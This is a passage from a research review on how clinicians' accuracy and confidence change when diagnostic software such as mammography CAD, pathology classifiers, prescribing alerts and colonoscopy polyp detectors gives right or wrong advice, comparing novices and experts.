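A larger experiment by Taplin and colleagues found a smaller effect than Alberdi's. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* (2006) reports that 19 radiologists read 341 selected mammograms with and without CAD in test sessions six months apart. Among women who developed cancer within a year, the radiologists' sensitivity for visible masses that CAD had marked was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. For visible masses that CAD had not marked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it.

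The radiologists therefore missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found and gained almost nothing from the correct marks. Overall sensitivity barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.0%. The same people read in both conditions, so differences between readers cannot explain the extra misses, although they might in Alberdi's experiment.

When AI fails to mark a cancer, readers can miss it even if they would usually find it on their own. In the Nottingham eye-tracking study of 2026, readers working alone found most of the cancers that a newer commercial tool had missed, but with AI they found fewer than half. The harm may be greater when the clinician finds the case difficult.

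### Harder slides in liver pathology

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of right and wrong advice on easier and harder cases. Eleven pathologists classified slides from 80 liver tumours as one of two types of cancer. They judged every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once alone and once with an image classifier's probability for each type.

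The researchers used the tumour's grade as a stand-in for difficulty. Grade 1 tumours still have features of the tissue they grew from, while grade 3 tumours usually do not. The first three results columns in the table come from the paper, and the last two use counts derived from the paper's percentages and confidence intervals.

| Slides | Pathologists alone | With right advice | With wrong advice | With all advice | Classifier alone |
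|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (grades 1 and 2) | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% | 93.8% | 86.5% |
| Harder (grade 3) | 76% | 94.7% | 31.0% | 74.5% | 68.2% |

When the classifier's advice was right, the pathologists' accuracy was 19 points higher than without it on the harder slides and 7 points higher on the easier ones. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 45 points lower than without it on the harder slides and 26 points lower on the easier ones. Kiani and colleagues suggest that the pathologists relied more on the classifier when a slide was difficult.

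These differences probably exaggerate the classifier's influence. The unaided figures cover all slides of a grade, and the slides that misled the classifier were probably harder for the pathologists too. In the extreme case, where right advice made no difference on the harder slides, the pathologists would have been right unaided in 71 of the 75 readings where the classifier was right. That would leave 13 correct answers in the 35 readings where it was wrong, or 37%, close to the 31% they achieved with the wrong advice.

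Comparing the same slides with and without advice avoids this problem. Across all grades, wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis by about three quarters, but this does not show how much more harm it did on the harder slides.

When right and wrong advice are combined, the classifier helped only on the easier slides. With it, the pathologists got 16 more of 770 easier readings right and 2 fewer of 110 harder ones. Only ten of the 80 slides were grade 3, so the small loss could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the classifier improved accuracy where the pathologists most needed help.

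Kiani and colleagues report that the effects of right and wrong advice held at all levels of experience, although each main group had only three members. Years in practice also poorly predicted who would find the slides difficult. Unaided, three pathologists with 16 to 29 years of experience who had not diagnosed these cancers for at least five years were right 84% of the time, and three trainees were right 86%.

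The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes the experiment as one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm. It adds that most studies of AI in pathology still use stored slides and that few have followed how pathologists behave when using these tools in practice.

### Complicated prescriptions

Workload had no such effect in a prescribing experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 students in the last two years of an Australian medical degree to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one unsafe medicine that the student should have left out.

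Simple scenarios listed three medicines, while complex ones listed eight and gave more information about the patient. In some simple scenarios, the software interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose. The students received correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Incorrect alerts failed to flag the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one.

| Scenario | Missed the error, no alerts | Missed the error, correct alerts | Missed the error, incorrect alerts | Left out a safe medicine after a false alarm |
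|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 64.2% |

Incorrect alerts caused many errors in all three kinds of scenario, but neither complexity nor interruption made a significant difference. When the alerts were incorrect, the students missed slightly fewer errors in the complex scenarios than in the simple ones.

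This does not contradict the findings on mammograms and slides, because the complex scenarios were hardly more difficult in the sense used there. Without alerts, students missed the error in 48% of complex scenarios and 46% of simple ones. The extra information gave them more to read but didn't make the error much harder to find. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a longer task and cannot show whether people are more easily misled when they find the decision hard.

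In a further analysis published in 2018, the researchers tested whether heavy mental load explained the missed errors. Students who missed errors had experienced less mental load than those who caught them, which suggests that some had put too little effort into checking, rather than having too much to do.

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi examined that possibility in 2019 using records of how students checked the drug information. Students checked less when they had alerts. When the alerts were incorrect, those who checked less made more errors. This fits the attention account, though students who check little may also know less about medicines. The experiment also included no senior doctors for comparison.

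### When advice helps on a difficult case

Rational weighting favours advice on difficult cases only if the tool copes with them better than the clinician does. To see how much this matters, suppose that their errors are unrelated and that the clinician switches equally often to right and wrong advice. Then:

change in accuracy = switching rate × (tool's accuracy − clinician's accuracy)

The switching rate here is how often the clinician adopts the tool's answer when only one of them is right. If a clinician is right on 60% of hard cases, the tool is right on 80% and the switching rate is 50%, the clinician's accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If the tool is right on only 40% of the same cases, the clinician's accuracy falls by 10 points.

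An earlier experiment shows that CAD can help radiologists detect very difficult cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that included 31 cancers missed at the original screening. The radiologists identified these cancers in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. CAD marked 16 of the 31, a higher proportion than the radiologists identified with or without it.

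But the radiologists also recalled more women without cancer, 23.9% compared with 16.9%. They may have found some of the extra cancers because they were more willing to recall anyone.

Clinicians can benefit from a tool that is less accurate than they are if they accept its right advice more readily than its wrong advice. The pathologists in Kiani's study apparently did this on the easier slides, where they improved even though the classifier was less accurate than they were. On the harder slides, they did not tell right advice from wrong well enough to benefit.

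Clinicians recognise cases that are hard for people more easily than cases that are hard for the tool. In Alberdi's 2004 study, six senior readers who knew where the cancers were estimated how many colleagues would recall each cancer. Their estimates correlated strongly with the actual results (0.84). Readers judged CAD less accurately. It had missed about twice the proportion of cancers that it missed in the original trial, but of ten readers questioned after using it, four thought the proportion was the same and five thought its marks had been more useful than in the trial.

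Relying more on software whenever a case feels difficult is therefore risky unless someone has tested the software on similar cases. R2 ImageChecker had a sensitivity of about 90% in earlier evaluations, but it marked only 4 of the 15 cancers that readers in the British trial found hardest.

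## Diagnostic confidence and changing one's mind

Doctors rarely know at the time which of their diagnoses are wrong, so how firmly they hold one depends partly on how certain they feel. But holding firm is sometimes a mistake. In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) describe premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) as the most common cause of diagnostic error. Confidence is therefore useful only if doctors are more confident when they are right.

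### What calibration means

Calibration is the match between how confident clinicians are and how often they are right. A doctor who feels 80% certain in each of 100 cases should be right in about 80 of them. If she is right in only 60, she is overconfident, and if she is right in 95, she is underconfident.

The table compares three hypothetical doctors who each feel 80% certain of their diagnosis in each of 100 cases. Each case has two possible diagnoses, the software's errors are unrelated to the doctors', and the doctors know how accurate the software is. When the software disagrees with them, they keep their own diagnosis only if they think it is more likely to be right than the software's.

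| Doctor | Right before the advice | With software that is right 70% of the time | With software that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80 | Keeps every diagnosis, 80 right | Follows the software, 90 right |
| Overconfident | 60 | Keeps every diagnosis, 60 right | Follows the software, 90 right |
| Underconfident | 95 | Keeps every diagnosis, 95 right | Follows the software, 90 right |

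The overconfident doctor would have got 70 cases right by following the weaker software, but because of her confidence she gets ten fewer. She also makes no harmful switches, so she would appear to have good judgment in an experiment that counted only those. The underconfident doctor loses five correct diagnoses by following the stronger software, because she abandons nine or ten correct answers and corrects only four or five mistakes.

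Good calibration alone does not help a doctor decide when to follow the software. The first doctor feels equally certain about every case, so she cannot use her confidence to identify which 20 diagnoses are wrong, and software that was right 80% of the time would not improve her accuracy. Suppose a colleague is also right in 80 of 100 cases, but feels 90% certain in half of them (45 right) and 70% certain in the other half (35 right). If he keeps his own diagnosis in the first half and follows the same software in the second, he makes twelve helpful switches and seven harmful ones, and gets 45 + 40 = 85 right.

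Clinicians can be good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and still misjudge their overall accuracy. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* surveyed anaesthesiology residents with 13 questions and recorded whether they were confident in each answer. They answered 81% correctly but felt confident about only 64%. They were right 90.8% of the time when they felt confident and 63.3% of the time when they did not.

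The survey describes the residents as underconfident, but its measure doesn't quite establish that. A resident who reports confidence only when at least 90% sure could be perfectly calibrated and still be right more often than she reports being confident. More worryingly, about half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer. They would have had the least reason to look for advice on those answers, where good advice would have helped most.

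Residents' confidence was also a partial guide to their accuracy on written cases. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents were about 0.9 standard deviations more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. That is a large difference by the usual standards of psychology, but residents were still confident in many of their incorrect diagnoses.

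### Students, residents and faculty

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) tested whether training improves the ability to tell when one's own diagnosis is correct. Senior medical students, senior residents and faculty internists read two- to four-page descriptions of difficult cases and listed possible diagnoses for each. The researchers counted a list as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on it.

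The later analysis probably uses data from the same sessions as the 1999 experiment with ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, since the numbers of participants and cases match and accuracy was almost the same. It covers what participants thought of their diagnoses before any software helped them.

Friedman and colleagues measured confidence indirectly, by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help with the case. They counted those who wouldn't as confident. Confidence and correctness matched when a participant was right and confident, or wrong and inclined to ask for help. The table combines figures from the paper with others that the lead author gave in *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005). Values marked "about" are derived from those figures.

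| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | about 25% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence matched correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Share of wrong lists held with confidence | about 7% | about 27% | about 26% |
| Share of correct lists held without confidence | about 66% | about 50% | about 46% |

Faculty were right more often than residents but hardly better at knowing when they were right. They felt confident about roughly a quarter of their wrong diagnosis lists and would have been slow to ask for advice on those. They also felt unsure about nearly half of their correct lists, so bad advice might have led them to abandon the right answer. Friedman warned that unnecessary help may undo a correct assessment.

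The students look best in the table mainly because they were usually wrong. A student who asked for help in every case would have matched confidence to correctness about 75% of the time, and the actual students did so 78% of the time. Friedman explained that the students knew the cases were too hard for them.

The kappa statistic gives a fairer comparison because it corrects for matches that would occur by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The students scored 0.349, the faculty 0.285 and the residents 0.227. All three scores are low, and the differences between them are much smaller than those between the raw percentages.

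Willingness to seek help is an imperfect measure of confidence. A careful internist might be 80% sure of a diagnosis and still ask a colleague because a mistake would be dangerous. Such caution would make some senior doctors look underconfident, but it would not explain the cases in which they were wrong and saw no need for help.

Some decision support programs give advice only when a doctor asks for it, which spares doctors unwanted suggestions. Friedman and colleagues concluded that decision support cannot rely entirely on doctors' own sense of when they need help. But showing advice in every case exposes doctors to wrong suggestions about diagnoses they already had right.

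Later research does not agree on whether beginners or experts are more overconfident:

- In a simulation of patients at risk of deterioration, *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, experienced nurses were generally overconfident and student nurses tended towards underconfidence.
- In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, which used images of skin disease, medical students were the most overconfident. They were less accurate than residents but about as confident.

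The conflict probably comes more from differences between the tasks than from a fixed effect of training. Students facing a four-page case full of unfamiliar findings can tell that they don't know enough to solve it. This is harder to notice when they are given a photograph and a short list of possible answers, because they can always find one that looks plausible.

Confidence may also depend partly on the person. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants rated their confidence on seven cases, and those who felt sure about one tended to feel sure about the others, with correlations between pairs of cases from about 0.48 to 0.73. Some of this must reflect ability, because a dentist who knows oral cancer well should feel more confident throughout. But to the extent that it reflects temperament, confidence is little help in deciding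 which particular diagnosis to reconsider.

### Confidence on hard cases

A 2013 experiment suggests that doctors' confidence barely falls when their accuracy does, so they may not be most open to advice on the cases where they need it. Researchers asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases online, two easier and two harder. The internists received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage they gave up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

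| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

From the easier to the harder cases, accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points and confidence by less than one point out of ten. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, the internists overestimated their accuracy by 58 points on the harder cases and by 17 points on the easier ones. These gaps are rough because nobody had told the internists to use the scale as a percentage, but a rating of 6.4 is too high for an accuracy of 6% on any sensible reading of the scale.

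A mediocre tool could be very valuable to such doctors and still have little influence on them. Software that was right in 40% of the harder cases would be about seven times as accurate as the internists. An internist who felt 64% certain would see no reason to accept its advice, even knowing how accurate it was. Rational weighting fails here because the doctor overestimates their own accuracy.

The internists asked for reference materials more often on the harder cases, so they noticed some of the difficulty. But those who felt more confident asked for fewer additional tests. There were only two cases at each difficulty level, so one deceptive case could also account for much of the gap.

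Friedman's faculty also found their cases difficult, but they were more often unsure of a correct diagnosis than confident in a wrong one. This is partly because doctors who are right in half their cases have many correct diagnoses to doubt. When doctors are right in only 6% of cases, nearly all the mismatches between their confidence and their correctness must be overconfidence, because they have almost no correct diagnoses to be unsure of.

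Confidence tracked difficulty somewhat better in the ear experiment by Hedman and colleagues, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 67% of the time on the 18 images that would later carry correct advice and 41% of the time on the three that would later carry wrong advice. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 6 on the first set and 3.2 on the second, so they had some sense that the three images were harder. Their lower confidence fairly reflected their accuracy, but it also left them more open to a wrong suggestion.

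### Do confident clinicians switch less?

Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, tested how confidence relates to changing one's mind about skin lesions. Fifty-two dermatologists looked at 25 images, rated how malignant each lesion seemed and said whether they would remove it. They then saw a computer system's rating and recommendation and could revise their own.

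When the system disagreed with them, the dermatologists changed their recommendation 24% of the time. They were significantly less likely to do so if they had been confident in their first decision. More experienced dermatologists also changed their minds less, but the correlation was slight. It made no difference whether the system advised removing the lesion or leaving it.

The 24% combines helpful and harmful switches, so the experiment shows that confidence made dermatologists less likely to change their diagnoses, but not that it protected them from wrong advice. A dermatologist who is sure of a wrong diagnosis also resists correct advice. To tell whether confidence is protective, researchers would need separate rates of helpful and harmful switches at each level of confidence.

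Some of the effect may also come from the lesions. Nearly every dermatologist would be confident about an obviously harmless mole and would have good reason to reject a contrary suggestion. If confidence varies mainly with the lesion, confident dermatologists may be no more resistant by nature than their colleagues. Comparing how different dermatologists respond to the same lesion would help to separate the effect of the lesion from that of the dermatologist.

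Küper and colleagues measured confidence in a similar way in their 2023 experiment. They counted a dermatologist's first rating as confident if it fell in the outer fifth at either end of the benign-to-malignant scale, rather than asking how sure the dermatologist was. They found that confidence did not alter the link between trust and reliance. This does not contradict Dreiseitl and Binder, because confident dermatologists could rely less on advice at every level of trust without changing that link.

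A slider's position is also an ambiguous sign of confidence. A dermatologist who places a lesion at 70 may be very sure that it is moderately suspicious. Someone who starts at 95 has to move further than someone who starts at 65 before the researchers count a changed decision, so people who give extreme ratings can seem harder to sway partly because of the scoring.

In a doctoral thesis, Goddard studied prescribing rather than image reading. General practitioners chose drugs in written scenarios. After seeing simulated advice, they made commission errors, which means they followed advice that was wrong. Age, experience with decision support and general trust in such software were not significantly associated with whether doctors switched prescriptions. Too few doctors responded for a planned comparison of those with and without time pressure, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that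 these factors don't matter.

The two results on trust can be reconciled, because Goddard's concerns general trust in decision support, while Küper's dermatologists rated their trust in the particular system they had just used, which did predict their reliance. Doctors may trust decision support in general and still doubt a particular suggestion. For the same reason, a questionnaire about confidence as a trait may predict switching less well than a rating of confidence in each case.

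In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the juniors rated their own skills low, but these were only general self-assessments. The juniors also differed from their seniors in skill, experience and confidence, and any of the three could explain their behaviour.

### What advice does to confidence

Confidence affects how clinicians respond to advice, and advice affects their confidence. When software gives the same diagnosis as a doctor, the doctor has good reason to feel more certain, because two sources are less likely to both be wrong than one alone. But both can give the same wrong diagnosis, and the doctor may then stop looking for the right one.

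Writers on decision support sometimes warn that advice raises confidence whether or not it is right. The ear experiment supports only half of that claim:

| | Accuracy, alone and with advice | Average confidence (1 to 6), alone and with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 images with correct advice | 67%, then 83% | 4.0, then 4.3 |
| 3 images with wrong advice | 41%, then 25% | 3.2, then 3.2 |

Correct advice raised both accuracy and confidence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 16 points but did not change confidence, so participants became overconfident relative to where they had started.

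Average confidence can stay the same even if some participants become more confident and others less. Some had already made the mistake that the fictitious AI suggested and may have felt reassured, while others had reached a different answer and may have felt less sure. Participants were wrong both before and after the bad advice in 411 of 777 decisions, and switched from right to wrong in only 174. A count of harmful switches excludes those 411 decisions. If the advice made some of these participants surer of their mistake, it could still harm a patient by discouraging a second examination or a referral.

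The autism experiment supports the warning less strongly than is sometimes thought. Leroy and colleagues found average confidence of 1.33 out of 2 with the software and 1.09 without it. Confidence was as high after wrong suggestions (1.40) as after right ones (1.31). In their discussion they call the overall rise significant, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.058), and the figure for wrong suggestions comes from only ten decisions.

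Agarwal and colleagues described a related problem among radiologists, double counting, which makes them too certain whenever the AI agrees with them.

### Does experience work through confidence?

Senior clinicians might resist advice because they feel more confident, or because experience helps them in some other way, such as by letting them notice a specific feature that the suggested diagnosis can't explain. If they resist only because they feel more confident, they will reject good and bad advice alike, unless their confidence also tracks their accuracy better.

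Several studies support the first step in the argument, that experience raises confidence. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, the more experienced optometrists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses, regardless of how the researchers presented the software's output. Trained clinicians in the autism experiment were also much more confident than trainees, although they made the correct decision only slightly more often (64% against 60%). Dreiseitl and Binder's study of dermatologists supports the second step, that confident clinicians change their minds less often.

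Two such links do not prove that experience affects switching through confidence, and their combined effect may be very small. If experience correlated at 0.3 with confidence, and confidence at −0.3 with switching, the path through confidence would produce a correlation of only −0.09 between experience and switching. That would fit the slight correlation that Dreiseitl and Binder found, but so would a small effect of experience unrelated to confidence.

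A direct test would compare junior and senior clinicians who were equally confident about a case. Suppose clinicians of every grade switch in 30% of disagreements when they feel unsure and in 10% when they feel confident. If juniors feel unsure in 60% of disagreements and seniors in 30%, juniors will switch 22% of the time and seniors 16%. The six-point gap comes entirely from confidence, and it disappears when researchers compare juniors and seniors at the same level of confidence.

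Now suppose that seniors switch in only 20% of disagreements when unsure and 5% when confident. Their overall rate falls to 9.5%, and a gap remains at each level of confidence. Experience must then also affect switching in ways other than through confidence, such as by giving seniors better reasons to reject the advice or making them distrust the software.

Küper and colleagues tested that last possibility and found that lower trust explained only part of the effect of experience. Confidence could explain some of the rest, but the researchers did not test this because they treated confidence as something that might change the effect of trust, not as a result of experience.

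Friedman's results give a reason to doubt that confidence alone would make seniors more selective. Faculty diagnosed more accurately than residents but were confident in about the same share of their wrong diagnoses. If that pattern holds when software gives advice, any extra confidence that comes with seniority will reduce both harmful and helpful switches, as happened among the experienced dermatologists in Küper's experiment. The most experienced doctors in the ear experiment do not fit this account, since they accepted more of the correct advice than students did. Researchers could explore the difference by asking doctors how confident they are in each diagnosis before showing the advice, then reporting harmful and helpful switches for juniors and seniors at each level of confidence.

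## Novice and expert endoscopists using polyp-detection tools

Almost all the evidence so far comes from stored images and written cases. Researchers have also tested decision support during live colonoscopies, in trials with thousands of patients.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel, then withdraws it slowly while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and endoscopists usually remove them during the same procedure.

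### Boxes, false alarms and missed polyps

Computer-aided detection (CADe) analyses live endoscopy video as the endoscopist withdraws the camera. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SmartEndo, which picks out areas that may contain a polyp and calculates a probability for each. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the system draws a green box around the area and sounds an alarm. The endoscopist then looks more closely and decides whether to remove anything.

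Many of the boxes these tools draw are false alarms set off by bubbles, stool or folds in the bowel wall. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a 2023 review, cites an analysis that found 27.3 false alarms per colonoscopy. Only 5.7% of them, or one or two per procedure, needed a closer look. Each look took an average of 4.8 seconds, which adds up to less than 10 seconds per procedure. A false alarm is more serious if it leads the endoscopist to remove harmless tissue, because removal can cause bleeding and a laboratory has to examine the tissue.

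Missing an adenoma can be dangerous because the patient goes home reassured and may develop cancer before the next colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that endoscopists miss about 26% of adenomas. It also cites a study in which trainees' miss rate fell below 25% only after about 450 procedures.

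Most trials measure the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Researchers can calculate it soon after the procedures, whereas cancers take years to appear. In observational studies, each one-percentage-point rise in ADR is associated with a fall of about 3% in the risk of cancer between colonoscopies. None of the trials Altal and colleagues reviewed tested whether computer-aided detection (CADe) itself prevents cancer.

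ADR also counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with five large ones, and it does not record whether the endoscopist removed harmless tissue or missed further adenomas.

### Trials in trainees and less experienced endoscopists

Altal and colleagues pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. With computer-aided detection, the endoscopists' adenoma detection rate was 1.17 times as high as without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.29). The increase was about seven percentage points, or one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 15 colonoscopies. The reviewers rated the certainty as moderate because endoscopists always knew whether the tool was on.

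The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would lie in a new, similar trial, was 0.95 to 1.46. CADe therefore probably helps less experienced endoscopists on average, but a particular training programme might not benefit. The trials found no difference in detection of advanced adenomas, the large or abnormal ones most likely to become cancer, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

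The table lists the trials from the least to the most experienced endoscopists.

| Trial | Earlier colonoscopies per endoscopist | ADR without CADe | ADR with CADe relative to without (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | None unsupervised | 16.2% | 1.28 (0.87 to 1.89) |
| Japan, 2024 | 0 to 20 | 61.0% | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.18) |
| Hong Kong, 2024 | Under 500 | 44.5% | 1.29 (1.12 to 1.49) |
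| United States, 2026 | Median of 84 in the first year of specialist training, 468 in the third | 34.9% | 1.16 (0.99 to 1.36) |
| Italy and Switzerland, 2022 | Under 2,000, working independently | 44.5% | 1.20 (1.02 to 1.40) |

The benefit did not shrink steadily as experience increased. But the trials used four different tools and very different patients, which could easily hide a modest effect of experience. There is also no evidence that beginners gain more than endoscopists in general, for whom a larger meta-analysis of 21 trials found a ratio of 1.24.

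In the Chinese and Japanese trials, an expert examined each patient again immediately after the trainee, which showed how many adenomas the trainee had missed. Japanese trainees missed 25.6% with CADe and 38.6% without it, even though their ADR did not improve. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, a 2025 review, Chinese novices missed 18.8% with the software and 43.7% without it, while experts working alone missed 27.0%. But the Chinese software also warned novices when they withdrew the camera too fast or inspected too little of the lining, so the detection boxes may not account for the whole difference.

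### Juniors and seniors with the same tool

Three recent studies compared endoscopists of different experience within the same hospitals or clinics. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025) compared an Austrian hospital's colonoscopies using CADe in 2020 with earlier ones done without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with CADe. Ham and colleagues compared rooms with and without CADe at a Korean hospital.

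| Study and endoscopists | Detection without CADe | Detection with CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Bernhofer: trainees (under 500 colonoscopies) | 21.5% | 42.9% |
| Bernhofer: intermediates (500 to 1,000) | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| Bernhofer: experts (over 2,000) | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| Pedersen: inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| Pedersen: experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Ham: first-year trainees | 27.2% | 51.5% |
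| Ham: experienced, low detectors | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Ham: experienced, high detectors | 39.2% | 45.8% |

Pedersen's figures are for polyps of at least 5 mm, and the others are ADRs.

Trainees appear to gain most in all three studies, but the doubling in Bernhofer and colleagues' study is hard to trust. It rests on only about 50 trainee colonoscopies with CADe, and about 15% of patients in the CADe group had come to have a known polyp removed, compared with 6.5% of the earlier patients. Detection of advanced adenomas also doubled across the whole study, which did not happen in the randomised trials. Ham's trainees performed only 33 colonoscopies with CADe.

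Pedersen and colleagues provide better evidence because they analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and compared each endoscopist with themselves. All seven inexperienced endoscopists found polyps more often with CADe. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three improved and three got worse. The inexperienced group had about 11 months more practice when they used the tool, which might explain some of their improvement. But after adjustment, the gain disappeared once the tool was removed.

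Trials of computer-aided detection (CADe) in experienced endoscopists have had mixed results. Altal and colleagues cite early trials with clear gains, but in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a 2024 international trial, the adenoma detection rate was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without it.

There is less evidence on specialty. In *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*, the combined ADR of a family physician and two general surgeons rose from 30% to 36% after their rural hospital introduced CADe. The study had no gastroenterologists for comparison.

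### Tissue the camera has not shown

CADe can analyse only what is on the screen. An adenoma behind a fold stays invisible to the software until the endoscopist flattens the fold or steers the camera round it, and leftover stool can hide others. Detection therefore has two parts:

chance of finding an adenoma = chance of exposing it × chance of noticing it once exposed

Suppose a careful trainee exposes 90% of adenomas but notices only 70% of those, and so finds 63%. If CADe raises the share noticed to 95%, the trainee finds about 86%. A hurried senior colleague exposes 50% and notices 90% of those, and so finds 45%. If CADe raises the colleague's share noticed to 95% as well, the colleague still finds only about 48%.

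This could explain why the low detectors in Ham and colleagues' study gained almost nothing, though each had performed at least 3,000 colonoscopies. They suggest that CADe adds little when the endoscopist does not examine the bowel carefully. But each group had only two endoscopists, and the high detectors' gain of 6.6 points was not statistically significant. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy*, a 2026 review, describes an Australian study with a contrasting result. Among endoscopists with an initial ADR below 55%, ADR was 63% with CADe and 44% without it. All four of Ham's experienced endoscopists would fall in that group.

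The software might also change how carefully endoscopists expose the bowel wall. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues surveyed endoscopists at Stanford after a trial in which computer-aided detection (CADe) had not improved detection (*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, 2024). Ten of 21 said the tool had made them concentrate more on exposing the lining. Six thought it might have led endoscopists to relax, which fits the attention account. The third of endoscopists with the highest adenoma detection rates agreed most with that explanation, but the middle third agreed least, so agreement did not rise or fall steadily with skill.

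### Wrong advice about the type of polyp

The best evidence on wrong advice in endoscopy concerns classifying polyps rather than detecting them. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, showed 21 endoscopists 504 short videos from real colonoscopies, each with one lesion. Ten of the endoscopists were experts with at least five years of experience, and 11 had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies.

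In the first session, the GI Genius software only drew a box around the lesion, and the endoscopists decided whether it was an adenoma. At least two weeks later, they saw the same videos with the software's diagnosis, which could change from frame to frame. The software was right about 85% of the time when it gave a clear answer. The endoscopists' overall accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%.

The researchers report odds ratios that compare the odds of a correct diagnosis with and without advice. The table also shows how often someone who was right 75% of the time without advice would be right with it.

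| Software's advice | Experts' odds ratio | 75% would become | Non-experts' odds ratio | 75% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.22 | 91% | 3.65 | 92% |
| Wrong | 0.45 | 57% | 0.63 | 65% |
| All advice | 1.15 | 78% | 1.61 | 83% |

Wrong advice reduced the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis more than the non-experts', the opposite of what most of the theories predict. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts were being cautious. The experts accepted the software's wrong "adenoma" diagnoses more often than the non-experts did, and in a clinic it is usually safer to remove a harmless polyp than to leave an adenoma behind.

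The difference between experts and non-experts may also come from their starting accuracy. Suppose that, on lesions the software gets wrong, experts are right 80% of the time alone and non-experts 50%, and that both groups are equally easy to sway, abandoning one in five correct answers when given wrong advice. The experts drop to 64% and the non-experts to 40%, which gives odds ratios of 0.44 and 0.67, close to the real results. The real gap in starting accuracy was probably smaller, so it may explain only part of the difference.

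The endoscopists' own confidence made a modest difference to whether they changed their minds. When they disagreed with the software's diagnosis, they switched to it in 60% of cases if they had felt very confident and 74% if their confidence had been low. How confident they thought the software was, which they judged partly from how steady its diagnosis was, mattered more. They adopted its diagnosis in 28% of disagreements when they rated its confidence very low and 89% when they rated it very high. However, they gave this rating in the same session as their final decision, so agreeing with the software may have led them to rate its confidence higher.

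Unlike endoscopists in a live procedure, the participants could work at their own pace and did not have to find the lesion. The unaided session always came first, so practice may have added to the apparent benefit. One of the researchers worked for Cosmo AI, a company linked to the tool's developer.

### Trust and delegation over a career

In the experiment, endoscopists could not choose whether to see the advice. In a clinic they can ignore the boxes or switch the software off, and whether they do may depend on their experience. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe, and describe how much of the detection the endoscopists delegated to it.

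Early-career endoscopists relied on CADe most. They often responded to every alert, including those for tiny polyps that might not matter, and said the tool made them less afraid of missing something. Mid-career endoscopists inspected the bowel themselves and used the software as a backup, and had learned to ignore false alarms. Late-career endoscopists doubted that it found important polyps and found its alert boxes distracting, and most had stopped using it. Some tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved.

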